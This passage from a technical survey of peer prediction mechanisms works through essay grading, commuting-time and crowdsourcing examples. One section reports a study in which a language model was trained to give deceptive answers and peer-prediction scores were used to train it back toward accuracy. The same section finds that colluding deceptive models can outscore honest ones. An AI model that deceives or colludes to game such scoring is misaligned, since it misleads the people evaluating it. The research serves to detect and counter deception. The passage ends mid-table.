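For a finite number of answers, the simplest learning method is still to count pairs. A standard result on estimating distributions says that, to bring the total error in n² frequencies below ε with probability 1 − δ, it takes a number of tasks of order

max(n², log(1/δ)) / ε².

This carries over directly when the payment depends only on signs, as in CA. The earlier requirement of n² log(1/δ)/ε² tasks multiplied n² by log(1/δ), whereas here only the larger of the two counts. For five grades, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number of tasks falls from 7,500 to 2,500, again with the hidden constant set to one.

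The ideal score is harder to estimate when f is smooth, because it then depends on the size of each ratio, and small probabilities are hard to estimate in relative terms. Schoenebeck and Yu assume that every pair that can occur has a probability above 2α, and their bound contains a factor of 1/α⁴. In the invented table for grades from one to five, the rarest pairs have probability 0.01, so α is below 0.005 and the factor exceeds 1.6 billion. If all n² pairs are possible, α can be at most 1/(2n²), and the whole bound grows at least as fast as n¹⁰.

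The number of tasks actually needed can be far lower. For the photographs, an approximate calculation shows that estimation errors lower honest participants' average score by about 2.4/T when the organiser learns Shannon scores from T photographs. Participants who merge apes with monkeys lose only about 0.8/T, because the organiser has fewer frequencies to estimate. Merging therefore earns a higher average score until the organiser has about 400 photographs to learn from, after which honesty earns more.

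Restricting the possible relations in advance gives a larger reduction in the number of tasks. Suppose the organiser can name a family of scoring functions that contains the ideal one and is not too rich, in a sense that Schoenebeck and Yu make precise. The organiser then picks the member of the family that would have paid the most on the learning tasks, which takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² tasks. This number does not depend on how many signals are possible, and there may even be infinitely many, as with measurements on a continuous scale. The complexity of the family affects only the constant factor.

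The paper claims an exponential improvement over earlier work. Its comparison table lists O(n) tasks for CA and O(log n) for the pairing mechanism, but does not define n. The number of participants would fit, because to keep the overall risk of a bad estimate at δ for n participants, the organiser must limit the risk for each to δ/n, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that risk. The number of signals would not fit, because the paper's bound for unrestricted signals grows with the square of that number. On either reading, an instructor who knows nothing about how five grades are related must still estimate 25 frequencies.

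### Two drivers on the same road

Schoenebeck and Yu illustrate the continuous case with commuting times. Each day a route has an expected driving time, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two drivers each experience that time plus their own random deviation, with standard deviation τ. Once the organiser knows the mean and spread of each driver's times, the relation between the two drivers' times depends only on the correlation ρ = σ²/(σ² + τ²), whereas a table of all possible pairs of times would be infinite.

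Let x and y be the two reported times, measured in standard deviations from the average. Dividing the joint density by the two marginal densities gives

ln R(x, y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − (ρ²x² − 2ρxy + ρ²y²) / (2(1 − ρ²)).

The paper's printed formula omits part of the marginal densities. If σ is twice τ, the correlation is 0.8. Two drivers who both report a time one standard deviation above average score 1.96 on the bonus task. If one driver's report is one standard deviation above average and the other's is one below, they score −2.49. Honest drivers earn 0.51 on average after the penalty.

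If the organiser estimates ρ as efficiently as possible from T days, the estimation error reduces honest drivers' average payment by about 1/(2T). After 100 days that is 0.005, or 1% of their payment. The loss is smaller than the general bound suggests, because small departures from the ideal function hardly change the payment. Dividing the times into ten bands and counting pairs would mean estimating 81 free quantities instead of one, so the same accuracy would take roughly eighty times as many days. The organiser would also need a rule for pairs of bands that never occurred together, since the logarithm of zero is not finite.

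Weak relations still require many tasks. If τ is twice σ, the correlation is only 0.2 and honest drivers earn 0.02, so the same loss of 0.005 is a quarter of their payment.

The assumed family must also contain the true ideal function. If accidents sometimes cause very long delays, the bell-curve family does not contain it, and the honest payment stays below the true dependence however many days of data are collected. Drivers could then gain by reporting smoothed figures that fit the assumed curve better. They can gain at most the gap between the honest payment and the true dependence, but the organiser may not know how large that gap is.

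### Estimating noise rates

The organiser can also estimate less by treating a peer's report as a noisy copy of the truth. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) does this for questions whose true answer is "yes" or "no". If the organiser knows how often the copy is wrong, they can correct the score so that participants earn, on average, what they would have earned if the organiser had known the truth.

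Let e₁ be the probability that the peer reports "no" when the truth is "yes", and e₀ the probability of the opposite mistake. Let B(a, y) be the score that a report a would earn against a known truth y. The corrected scores are

- if the peer reports "yes": [(1 − e₀) · B(a, yes) − e₁ · B(a, no)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
- if the peer reports "no": [(1 − e₁) · B(a, no) − e₀ · B(a, yes)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Take the people who labelled chemical compounds, with e₁ = 0.095 and e₀ = 0.283, and let B pay 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The corrected payments are:

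| | Peer reports "yes" | Peer reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reports "yes" | 1.15 | −0.45 |
| Participant reports "no" | −0.15 | 1.45 |

If the truth is "yes", a report of "yes" earns 1.15 with probability 0.905 and −0.45 otherwise, which averages 1. However, each payment also varies more by chance, and this variation rises steeply as e₁ + e₀ approaches 1, where the peer's report carries no information.

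The organiser usually doesn't know the error rates, and estimates them from three frequencies: how often a random report is "yes", how often two random reports on the same task are both "yes", and how often three are. If the share of tasks whose true answer is "yes" is π, these frequencies should equal

- π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀
- π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²
- π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³

Three equations determine the three unknowns, except that swapping "yes" and "no" throughout gives a second solution. To choose between them, the organiser must know which of the two true answers is more common, and the two must not be equally common. Liu and Chen suggest adding tasks with known answers to unbalance the set if necessary. A slight imbalance doesn't help much, because when the organiser already knows π, their formula for e₀ divides by the difference between the two shares. This multiplies errors in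 one of the estimated quantities by about 2.7 for the compounds and by about 25 for a split of 51 to 49.

This doesn't reduce the number of tasks for a single pair of participants, because with two possible answers there are only a few numbers to estimate anyway. It helps in large groups, where the organiser gives each task to three people, picks one of the other two at random as each person's reference, and needs only the group's average error rates. For a course with 1,000 students, the organiser then estimates two error rates instead of 499,500 matrices, and each student may mark just one or two essays. With N participants and M tasks, the error in the payment is of order 1/N + √(log M / M). The 1/N term arises because the equations treat people's different error rates as one average.

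In return, the organiser must accept the assumptions of the Dawid-Skene model, which are that every task has a true answer, that participants' errors are independent, and that each participant has the same error rates on every task. The first assumption doesn't fit opinions about a restaurant's ambience, and the second fails when graders are all impressed by the same elegant but mistaken essay. If the assumptions hold and the average report is informative, honesty is the best consistent strategy whatever the others do, up to the estimation error.

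Experiments support using the scores to measure quality. On seven sets of human judgements, Liu and Chen found that scores computed without the true answers ranked participants much like scores computed with those answers. The later journal version, *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023), also tests the method on data from human forecasters. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied it to forecasts of whether published scientific findings would replicate, giving more weight to forecasters with higher surrogate scores. The project did not have the outcomes, so it could not establish whether it had found the best forecasters.

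### A predictor trained on other data

All these methods learn from the participants' own reports. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that the ratio R can be written as the probability of Ruth's report given everyone else's reports, divided by its probability without that information. So any program that predicts her report can be used to compute the scores. The program can draw on all the other reports at once, which helps if most of them are noise. If only Ruth and Karl in a class of a hundred read the essays, a randomly chosen peer is seldom Karl, but a good predictor can learn to rely on his reports.

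Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model as the predictor, and the participants whose answers it scores are language models too. The predictor, which they call the expert, has learned from large amounts of text beforehand. It sees three past questions with the answers of two participants, the source and the target. It then sees a new question and the source's answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the target's actual answer. They repeat this with all the source's answers removed. The source's score is

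ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the Shannon mutual information between the two answers. Kong and Schoenebeck had proved this for the logarithmic scoring rule. The answers here were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, including the reasoning, so no organiser could have counted how often each pair occurred.

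The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains and models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. The recovery was smaller when a 7-billion-parameter model graded the answers directly.

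As an evaluation of single answers, the method was less consistent. The researchers paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model and counted how often the honest one scored higher. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the share ranged from 44% to 81%, where guessing would give 50%. They also measured the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness:

| Expert's parameters | Peer prediction | Direct grading by the same model |
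|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out the answer alone and so has less use for the source. That would explain a correlation near zero, but hardly a negative one. Averages over whole domains agreed better with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the organiser still needs some answers that can be checked.

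### What the predictor has to get right

As with any logarithmic score, if the other participants are honest, a source's gain from lying is at most the average error in the expert's predictions from honest answers. The prediction made without the source's answer does not affect this incentive, because the source cannot influence it.

Ruling out profitable collusion is harder. If all participants change their answers together, the expert may underestimate how common the new answers are until it sees the source's answers, and the score then exceeds the true mutual information. The pairing mechanism prevents this by subtracting a penalty computed from different tasks, but the language-model score has no such penalty. In their main theorem, Qiu and colleagues instead assume that the expert and all participants share the same correct beliefs, and that in any other equilibrium the expert interprets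 the dishonest answers correctly. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still tended to score higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three.

A second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided there are many experts and many participants. Its bound depends on how strongly answers are related and how far beliefs diverge. Even if these two quantities add up to only 1, a question with four options needs about 720 experts and 720 participants for a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%. The experiments mostly used one expert and a few participants.

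## Can assumptions, belief reports or other data replace the estimate?

An organiser who uses CA or bases payments on mutual information has to learn how each answer is related to every other. Some mechanisms avoid this by making stronger assumptions about the participants, asking them to predict each other's answers, or having a trusted person check some of the work. In the table, n is the number of possible answers.

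| What the organiser relies on | Assumption | Still to estimate | Tasks and participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common each answer is | Seeing an answer raises its own probability by the largest factor | n frequencies | Many similar tasks; each participant may do only one |
| How often two people agree on each answer | Participants are interchangeable | n frequencies | Many similar tasks with two participants on each; each participant may do only one |
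| Comparisons between items | Preferences are shared and transitive | Nothing | Three items and three participants, with one comparison each |
| Predictions about others | Participants start from the same beliefs | Nothing | One task; three participants if there are two answers |
| Checked answers | A trusted person can judge the tasks | Nothing | Any number of participants; some tasks checked |

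### Paying more for rarer answers

The peer truth serum pays a participant for matching a peer and divides the payment by the frequency of the answer, so a match on a rare answer pays more. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, take the frequencies from the reports on the whole batch of tasks, leaving out the participant's own. They then subtract 1 from every payment. In the pass/fail example, a match on "pass" pays 1/0.55 − 1 = 0.82, a match on "fail" pays 1/0.45 − 1 = 1.22, and a mismatch costs 1. If Karl is honest, Ruth expects:

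| | Ruth reports "pass" | Ruth reports "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth judges "pass" | 0.727/0.55 − 1 = +0.32 | 0.273/0.45 − 1 = −0.39 |
| Ruth judges "fail" | 0.333/0.55 − 1 = −0.39 | 0.667/0.45 − 1 = +0.48 |

Honest graders score 0.39 on average. If Ruth doesn't read the essay, she matches Karl's "pass" with a probability equal to the frequency of "pass", so her expected score is zero whichever grade she reports.

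The rule requires that seeing an answer raise the probability that a peer gives the same answer by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. *Peer Truth Serum* calls this the self-predicting condition. It is weaker than the categorical condition because it allows neighbouring answers to become more likely too. The invented table for grades from one to five satisfies it. Honest graders there earn 1.00 on average, while graders who merge 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 earn 0.75. Merging paid more than honesty under plain agreement, but it pays less here because the merged grades are more common, so each match on them is worth less.

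For five grades, the organiser learns five frequencies instead of 25. With two possible answers, the estimates can be rough. Ruth prefers honesty as long as the estimated share of "pass" is between 0.33 and 0.73, the same range as for the shadowing method. The estimates must be more accurate when the possible answers are similar. By the bound in *Peer Truth Serum*, honesty remains the best strategy in the five-grade example if every estimated frequency is within about 8% of its true value. For a grade that makes up a fifth of all reports, reaching that accuracy with 95% confidence takes about 2,600 reports on different essays. With very few tasks, the condition for honesty also becomes stricter. Radanovic and colleagues note that their rule is equivalent to the Dasgupta-Ghosh mechanism if the frequencies come from only two tasks.

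Estimating the frequencies from the reports also removes the reward for failing every essay. If the organiser fixed the frequencies at their true values, 0.55 and 0.45, two graders who did this would earn 1.22 each time, three times the honest average. When the frequencies come from the reports, "fail" has a frequency of 1 because it is the only answer, and the payment drops to zero. Shnayder and colleagues point out that mechanisms of this kind would need a large population even if the designer knew the true distribution.

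*Peer Truth Serum* also considers an organiser who publishes running frequencies that may be wrong. If the published share of "pass" is 0.80, Ruth should expect to earn most by reporting "fail" even for an essay she would pass, since 0.273/0.20 is more than 0.727/0.80. Her lie moves the published share towards the truth. The paper proves that the frequencies still converge to the correct values if participants know which answers the published figures overstate.

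### Counting agreements instead of answers

The self-predicting condition can fail for an answer adjacent to a rare one. Suppose 2% of diners' ratings are one star and 30% are two stars. A diner who would give two stars thinks a peer will give two stars with probability 0.50 and one star with probability 0.05. These probabilities are 1.7 times the overall rate for two stars and 2.5 times the overall rate for one star, so under the peer truth serum she expects a higher payment if she reports one star.

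Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2015), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, instead divide by the square root of the frequency with which two people agree on the answer. Suppose two diners both give two stars 15% of the time and both give one star 0.5% of the time. The honest two-star report earns 0.50/√0.15 = 1.29 on average, and the exaggerated one-star report 0.05/√0.005 = 0.71.

In general, a participant with signal i prefers reporting i to reporting j if

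√(P(i, i) · P(j, j)) > P(i, j).

If everyone who does a task draws an answer independently from the same distribution, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the left side is at least as large as the right. It is strictly larger unless the two answers carry the same information about the task. So the rule requires no condition on which answers go together, but it does require interchangeable participants, and it fails if Ruth and Karl have opposite tastes.

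For the original pass/fail matrix, honest graders earn √0.40 + √0.30 = 1.18 on average. If all graders choose their reports in the same way without looking at the essays, they earn 1.

Kamble and colleagues emphasise that each participant may do a single task, whereas CA requires each pair to have many tasks in common. A class of 1,000 could mark 500 essays, with each student marking one. But an instructor who assumes that students are interchangeable can also pool their reports for CA. Kamble and colleagues' method still has the advantage that the organiser estimates n frequencies instead of n².

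Some of those frequencies take a lot of data to estimate, because agreements on a rare answer are much rarer than the answer itself. In the restaurant example, two diners both give one star at only one restaurant in 200. An organiser with data on 200 restaurants has a 37% chance of seeing no such agreement, in which case the rule pays nothing for a one-star answer. Kamble and colleagues' theorem shows only that some finite number of tasks is enough, and that this number depends on how close the two sides of the inequality are.

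Their guarantee also covers only equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. If all the graders of one essay agree to fail it while everyone else is honest, each of them earns 1/√0.30 = 1.83, because so few reports barely change the frequencies.

### Comparisons that check one another

Most multi-task mechanisms require independent tasks, but the organiser can sometimes use a known connection between tasks. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) does this for comparisons of two items, such as essays or language model outputs. Suppose Ruth prefers essay A to essay B. The organiser finds one student who compared B with a third essay, C, and another who compared A with C. Ruth earns 2 if their answers rank A above C and C above B, loses 2 if they rank B above C and C above A, and otherwise earns nothing.

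The rule assumes strong stochastic transitivity: if most graders prefer A to C and most prefer C to B, then an even larger majority must prefer A to B. Many standard ranking models have this property. The rule also assumes that any two essays are equally likely to win before anyone reads them. Under these assumptions, if Ruth prefers A to B, she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A.

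For example, suppose all six orders of the three essays are equally likely. A grader correctly compares essays that are adjacent in the order with probability 0.7, and the best with the worst with probability 0.9. After preferring A to B, Ruth expects C to beat B with probability 0.58 and to beat A with probability 0.42. She earns 2 × (0.58 − 0.42) = 0.32 on average if she is honest, and loses the same amount if she lies.

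The organiser estimates nothing and needs only three participants with one comparison each. Giving everyone suitable peers may require up to six times as many comparisons as the organiser would otherwise collect. Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive average payment for their recorded preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The sample was favourable because the researchers had selected women of similar age and background to limit disagreement. They report that the rule also worked with looser selection, but they expect it to fail when preferences are polarised. For example, someone who wants the newest phone technology may gain by misreporting when matched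 with two people who want a cheap and reliable phone.

The same payment works whenever the organiser knows that one peer is more likely than another to agree with Ruth, whatever she observes. On a social network, the two peers could be a friend and a stranger. Chen and colleagues tried this with data from the music site Last.fm, where the question was whether each user listened to Lady Gaga. Truthful answers earned 0.37 on average and random ones about zero.

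### Asking for predictions

Participants may already know the relation that the organiser is trying to learn. Ruth's two beliefs about whether another grader will pass an essay, 0.727 if she would pass it and 0.333 if she would fail it, determine the whole matrix. The overall share of passes, r, must satisfy

r = 0.727r + 0.333(1 − r),

so r is 0.55, and both graders pass an essay with probability 0.55 × 0.727 = 0.40. One accurate prediction from a grader who would pass the essay and one from a grader who would fail it therefore contain as much information as a very large sample of reports.

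Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, proposed in 2004, asks each participant for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) describes its score as the sum of two parts. One rewards accurate predictions. The other is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so an answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted.

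Suppose half the essays are good, and 86% of graders would pass a good essay while 24% would pass a bad one. These assumptions reproduce Ruth and Karl's matrix. On a good essay, the geometric mean of the predictions for "pass" is 65%, so "pass" earns ln(0.86/0.65) = 0.28, while "fail" earns −0.80. Ruth doesn't know whether the essay is good, but if she would pass it, she expects 0.10 from reporting "pass" and −0.56 from reporting "fail".

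One essay is enough, but many people must grade it. The number of graders needed depends on beliefs that the organiser doesn't know. In an example by Witkowski and Parkes with only three participants, a participant earns −0.45 on average by being honest and 0.30 by lying.

Their own version works with three or more participants, but only for questions with two answers. It is the shadowing method with Karl's prediction in place of a learned frequency. The organiser adjusts Karl's prediction by the prediction itself or its distance from 100%, whichever is smaller, and scores the result as a forecast of a third student's report. If Ruth would pass the essay, she expects 0.79 from saying so and 0.66 from lying. If she would fail it, she expects 0.74 from saying so and 0.59 from lying. She also receives a score for the accuracy of her own prediction.

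*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the method to more than two answers. The payment for a match is 1 divided by the peer's predicted probability of that answer, according to a summary in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). This is the peer truth serum with a stated belief in place of a frequency.

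All these methods assume that participants start from the same beliefs and can put them into numbers. On a five-point scale, each person has to state four probabilities for every essay. One person's mistaken predictions can also change another's incentives. If Karl predicts 90% for every essay, the organiser turns Ruth's report into a forecast of either 100% or 80%. When she would pass an essay, her own belief is 73%, which is closer to 80% than to 100%, so she does better by reporting "fail". A prediction depends on one student's judgement, whereas a class frequency averages many reports. Prelec's original score also sets no limit on what a participant can lose by predicting 0% or 100%.

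People may find it easier to bet than to report probabilities. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes two experiments by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee on peer betting, in which people bet on one another's answers. In a task where people guessed which box of coloured marbles was correct, peer betting increased effort, though by less than betting on the correct box did. In a survey about infectious disease, it raised the number of people who admitted breaking safety guidance by 10%, which suggests that people answered more honestly. But participants also reported understanding the survey less well.

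### Checking some of the work

Students who want their reports to match can agree more easily on some features of an essay than on its quality. Suppose half the essays are longer than three pages, and length is unrelated to quality. If Ruth and Karl pass exactly the long ones, their reports on the same essay always match, and their reports on two different essays match half the time. Paying for agreement minus chance agreement then gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per essay, compared with 0.195 for honest grading. The peer truth serum would pay them 1.00 instead of 0.39.

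Gao and colleagues proved that no detail-free mechanism can always prevent this using participants' reports alone. The organiser cannot tell whether the reports come from reading or from counting pages. If both produce the same distribution of reports, they earn the same payments, but counting pages takes less work. Strong truthfulness doesn't rule this out, because it covers only strategies based on the intended signal. Radanovic and colleagues advise using tasks that look alike. But even the essays' titles could serve as a cue, for example if students pass every essay whose title begins with a letter from A to M.

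Gao and colleagues' remedy is to have a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, mark a random sample of the essays. The instructor pays Ruth for agreeing with the trusted grades on these essays, minus chance agreement, and pays her a flat amount for the others. Suppose her judgements are related to the trusted grader's as they are to Karl's, and reading an essay takes effort she values at 0.02. Honest grading earns 0.195 on a checked essay, while grading by page count earns nothing. She prefers to read if the probability of a check is at least 0.02/0.195, or about 10%. Her choice doesn't depend on what other students do, so nobody has to estimate how students' grades are related.

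If the instructor adds peer prediction for the unchecked essays, honest students earn 0.195 − 0.02 = 0.175 per essay, whether or not anyone checks it. Students who all use the page count earn 0.5 on every unchecked essay. The instructor then has to check at least 65% of the essays, instead of 10%, for honest students to earn as much as students who use the page count. Gao and colleagues proved that spot checks with flat payments never need more checks than spot checks combined with any of the detail-free peer prediction mechanisms they knew of. Their result requires peer prediction to make honesty the best equilibrium for every participant.

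The result matters less if participants are unlikely to settle on a shared cue, as may be the case for strangers on a crowd-work site. Peer prediction might then need no checks at all. Gao and colleagues also count the cost of checking but not the cost of payments, which is close to zero when students earn course credit. They report that a scheme of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

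Spot checks need questions that a trusted person can answer, so they don't help with matters of taste. Surrogate scoring rules don't require a trusted grader, but they assume that participants' errors are independent, which is false when students all grade by page count.

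## How can a mechanism pay correctly without estimating the relation?

An organiser can pay for dependence without knowing its strength or sign. The payment formula only has to be an unbiased estimator, meaning that it has the right average for every information structure. A single payment may be far off, but this doesn't matter to participants who maximise their average payment. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck had proposed paying for mutual information, but Shannon mutual information has no such formula for a fixed number of tasks. Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* introduces a measure that has one, based on the determinant, a number that one can calculate from any square table. Kong named the mechanism Determinant Mutual Information, or DMI.

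### Two answers and four essays

In a table with two rows and two columns, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. With two answers, the determinant of P always equals the Delta entry for "pass" with "pass", which is 0.0975 for Ruth and Karl. If a, b, c and d are the four probabilities in reading order, the Delta entry is

a − (a + b)(a + c) = a(1 − a − b − c) − bc = ad − bc,

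because the four probabilities add up to 1. The instructor would like to pay in proportion to the square of this number, which is the same whether tastes are shared or opposed.

Estimating the determinant and squaring the estimate doesn't work. Suppose the instructor takes two essays and tallies the pairs of reports in a table. The table's determinant is +1 if each student passes exactly one essay and they pass the same one. It is −1 if they pass different ones, and 0 if either student gives both essays the same mark. Its average is 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195 for honest graders and zero for coin tossers. But squaring turns −1 into +1, so the two no longer cancel and coin tossers would average 0.25. If 90% of essays deserve a pass, two graders who always recognise which ones do would average only 0.18.

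DMI instead multiplies the determinants from two separate pairs of essays. The two pairs are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. Honest graders average 0.195 × 0.195 = 0.038 if they have similar tastes, and (−0.195) × (−0.195) = 0.038 if they have opposite ones. Coin tossers average zero. Here are some possible outcomes when Ruth reports "pass, fail" on the first pair and "fail, pass" on the second:

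| Karl's reports on essays 1 and 2 | Karl's reports on essays 3 and 4 | Determinants | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, fail | fail, pass | +1 and +1 | +1 |
| fail, pass | pass, fail | −1 and −1 | +1 |
| pass, fail | pass, fail | +1 and −1 | −1 |
| pass, pass | fail, pass | 0 and +1 | 0 |

Karl agrees with Ruth about everything in the first row and disagrees with her about everything in the second, but the payment is the same. They lose money only if the two pairs suggest different relations.

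Suppose Ruth reports "pass" with probability s when she thinks an essay should pass, and with probability t when she thinks it should fail. This multiplies the determinant by s − t and her expected payment by (s − t)². If she reports honestly, s = 1 and t = 0, so the factor is 1. If she instead tosses a coin for each essay she thinks should fail, t rises to 0.5 and her expected payment falls to a quarter of the honest amount. If she ignores the essays, s equals t and her expected payment is zero.

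Karl's strategy contributes a similar factor, which Ruth cannot influence. If he alone swaps his labels, an honest Ruth still averages 0.038.

### More than two answers

For a question with n possible answers, DMI needs at least 2n tasks that both participants do, so four for "pass" or "fail" and ten for grades from one to five. The organiser proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into two groups of at least n tasks each.
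2. For each group, make a table with n rows and n columns, and tally how often each pair of reports occurs.
3. Pay the product of the two tables' determinants.

With more than two participants, the organiser calculates a participant's payment against each peer and adds these up. Kong notes that participants don't all have to do the same tasks, as long as each shares at least 2n tasks with others. Participants may also hold different beliefs about P.

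The determinant of a larger table is a sum with one term for each way to choose one cell from every row so that no two are in the same column. Each term is the product of the chosen entries, with a plus sign if an even number of column swaps moves the chosen cells onto the diagonal and a minus sign if it takes an odd number.

The average determinant of a tally follows from this definition. Let Q be the joint probability matrix of the reports, and let a group contain N tasks. Take three answers, and one choice of cells: row 1 with column 2, row 2 with column 1, and row 3 with column 3. The product of these three tallies counts the ways to pick one task with reports (1, 2), one with reports (2, 1) and one with reports (3, 3). The three tasks must be different, because each task has only one pair of reports, so they are independent. Any three given tasks, taken in order, therefore show these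 reports with probability Q(1, 2) · Q(2, 1) · Q(3, 3). There are N(N − 1)(N − 2) ways to pick three tasks in order, whichever cells were chosen. In general,

average determinant of the tally = N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1) · det Q.

This also explains why each group needs at least n tasks. With fewer, one of the factors is zero and so is the determinant.

The two groups contain different tasks, so their determinants are independent. The expected payment is therefore a constant times (det Q)². The constant depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the organiser can divide by it. Kong illustrates the mechanism with eleven yes/no questions on which two participants tend to disagree. The two determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment before scaling is their product, 24.

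### Why distorting the reports doesn't pay

Let A be the matrix of Ruth's consistent strategy, in which A(i, r) is the probability that she reports r after seeing signal i, and let B be the matrix of Karl's. The determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants, so

det Q = det A · det P · det B.

Ruth's strategy therefore multiplies the expected payment by (det A)². Kong proves that this factor is never above 1.

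To see this more quickly, suppose Ruth writes a list in advance, with one report for each possible signal, drawn independently according to A. Each product in det A is the probability of one particular list that contains every answer exactly once. So det A is the total probability of the lists with a plus sign minus that of the lists with a minus sign. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so det A lies between −1 and 1. It equals −1 or 1 only if her list always contains every answer exactly once. Since she draws the reports independently, that requires a fixed and different report for each signal. The only strategies with a factor of 1 are therefore honesty and relabelling.

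Dominant truthfulness follows because Ruth's honest factor of 1 is the largest available, whatever consistent strategy Karl uses. If det P and det B are not zero, every strategy except a relabelling earns her strictly less. Informed truthfulness also follows if det P is not zero, because distortions by both students multiply the honest payment by two factors of at most 1, and a student who ignores the signals has a factor of zero. The proof covers only consistent strategies. Frongillo examines what happens when participants choose their reports after seeing the whole batch.

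DMI is not strongly truthful, because Ruth can swap "pass" and "fail" in her reports and earn as much as before, even if Karl doesn't swap his. An organiser who doesn't know whether tastes are shared or opposed cannot avoid some tie of this kind. In practice the organiser relies on participants having no reason to prefer the wrong labels.

Merging two labels, however, reduces a participant's expected payment to zero. In the example of apes, monkeys and leopards, the determinant of P is 0.0021. If Ruth writes "ape" for every monkey, the row for "monkey" contains only zeros, so the determinant is zero. CA, by contrast, pays as much when both participants merge these labels as when both are honest.

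DMI also works for Lena, who thinks 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst. Her honest grades earn as much as they would if she had read the instructions correctly, and the instructor doesn't have to discover her mistake or sort the students into clusters.

The multiplication rule also allows the instructor to rank graders. Under the Dawid-Skene model, a student's expected payment from any given peer is proportional to the squared determinant of the student's own confusion matrix. If the two true grades are equally common and each grader is equally accurate on both, graders with rescaled accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 earn expected payments in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36 from any informative third grader. Kong proved that, with at least three informative participants, differences in expected payment are proportional to differences in quality, as measured by the squared determinant.

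### A payment that does not depend on the order

The payment from Kong's formula depends on how the organiser groups the tasks. Suppose both students pass essays 1 and 4 and fail essays 2 and 3. They earn 1 if the organiser groups essay 1 with 2 and essay 3 with 4, but nothing if the organiser groups essay 1 with 4 and essay 2 with 3.

Aznag and colleagues remove this element of luck by averaging over all orders of the tasks. Four essays can form two pairs in three ways. When both students pass the same two essays and fail the other two, two of the three ways give 1 and the third gives 0, so the average is 2/3. When each of the four possible pairs of reports occurs once, only one way gives a payment other than zero, and that payment is −1, so the average is −1/3. Aznag and colleagues also multiply the payments by 4, so that the expected payment is 16(det Q)². Graders who always agree and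 pass half the essays then average 1. The whole payment rule fits in a small table, to which the last two columns add how often each case occurs:

| Reports on four essays | Payment | Honest Ruth and Karl | Two coin tossers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass two, both fail two | 8/3 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Only Ruth passes two, only Karl passes the other two | 8/3 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Each of the four pairs of reports once | −4/3 | 6.5% | 9.4% |
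| Anything else | 0 | 84.6% | 85.9% |

Honest graders earn 0.152 on average, which is 16 × 0.0975². Coin tossers gain 0.125 on average from the first two rows and lose the same amount in the third. Most batches pay nothing in either case.

Aznag and colleagues also give a formula for any larger number of tasks T. Let a be the number of essays that both students pass, d the number that both fail, and b and c the numbers that only Ruth or only Karl passes. The payment is

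16 · [a(a − 1)d(d − 1) + b(b − 1)c(c − 1) − 2abcd] / [T(T − 1)(T − 2)(T − 3)].

The bracket in the numerator resembles the square of ad − bc, which is a²d² + b²c² − 2abcd. Replacing a² with a(a − 1), and the other squares likewise, keeps any essay from counting twice, which makes the average exact. In the earlier example of 20 bonus essays, Ruth and Karl both passed nine and both failed five, Ruth alone passed two, and Karl alone passed four. The formula pays them 0.10. Of all formulas that use the same number of tasks and have the same average, this one varies least.

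### Related answers that earn nothing

The determinant is zero whenever one row of P is a weighted sum of the other rows. Mathematicians say that such a matrix lacks full rank. With two answers this happens only if the answers are unrelated, but with three or more it can also happen when they are related. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* gives the following example, to which the labels are an addition:

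| | Karl: "yes" | Karl: "no" | Karl: "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: "yes" | 3/18 | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| Ruth: "no" | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |
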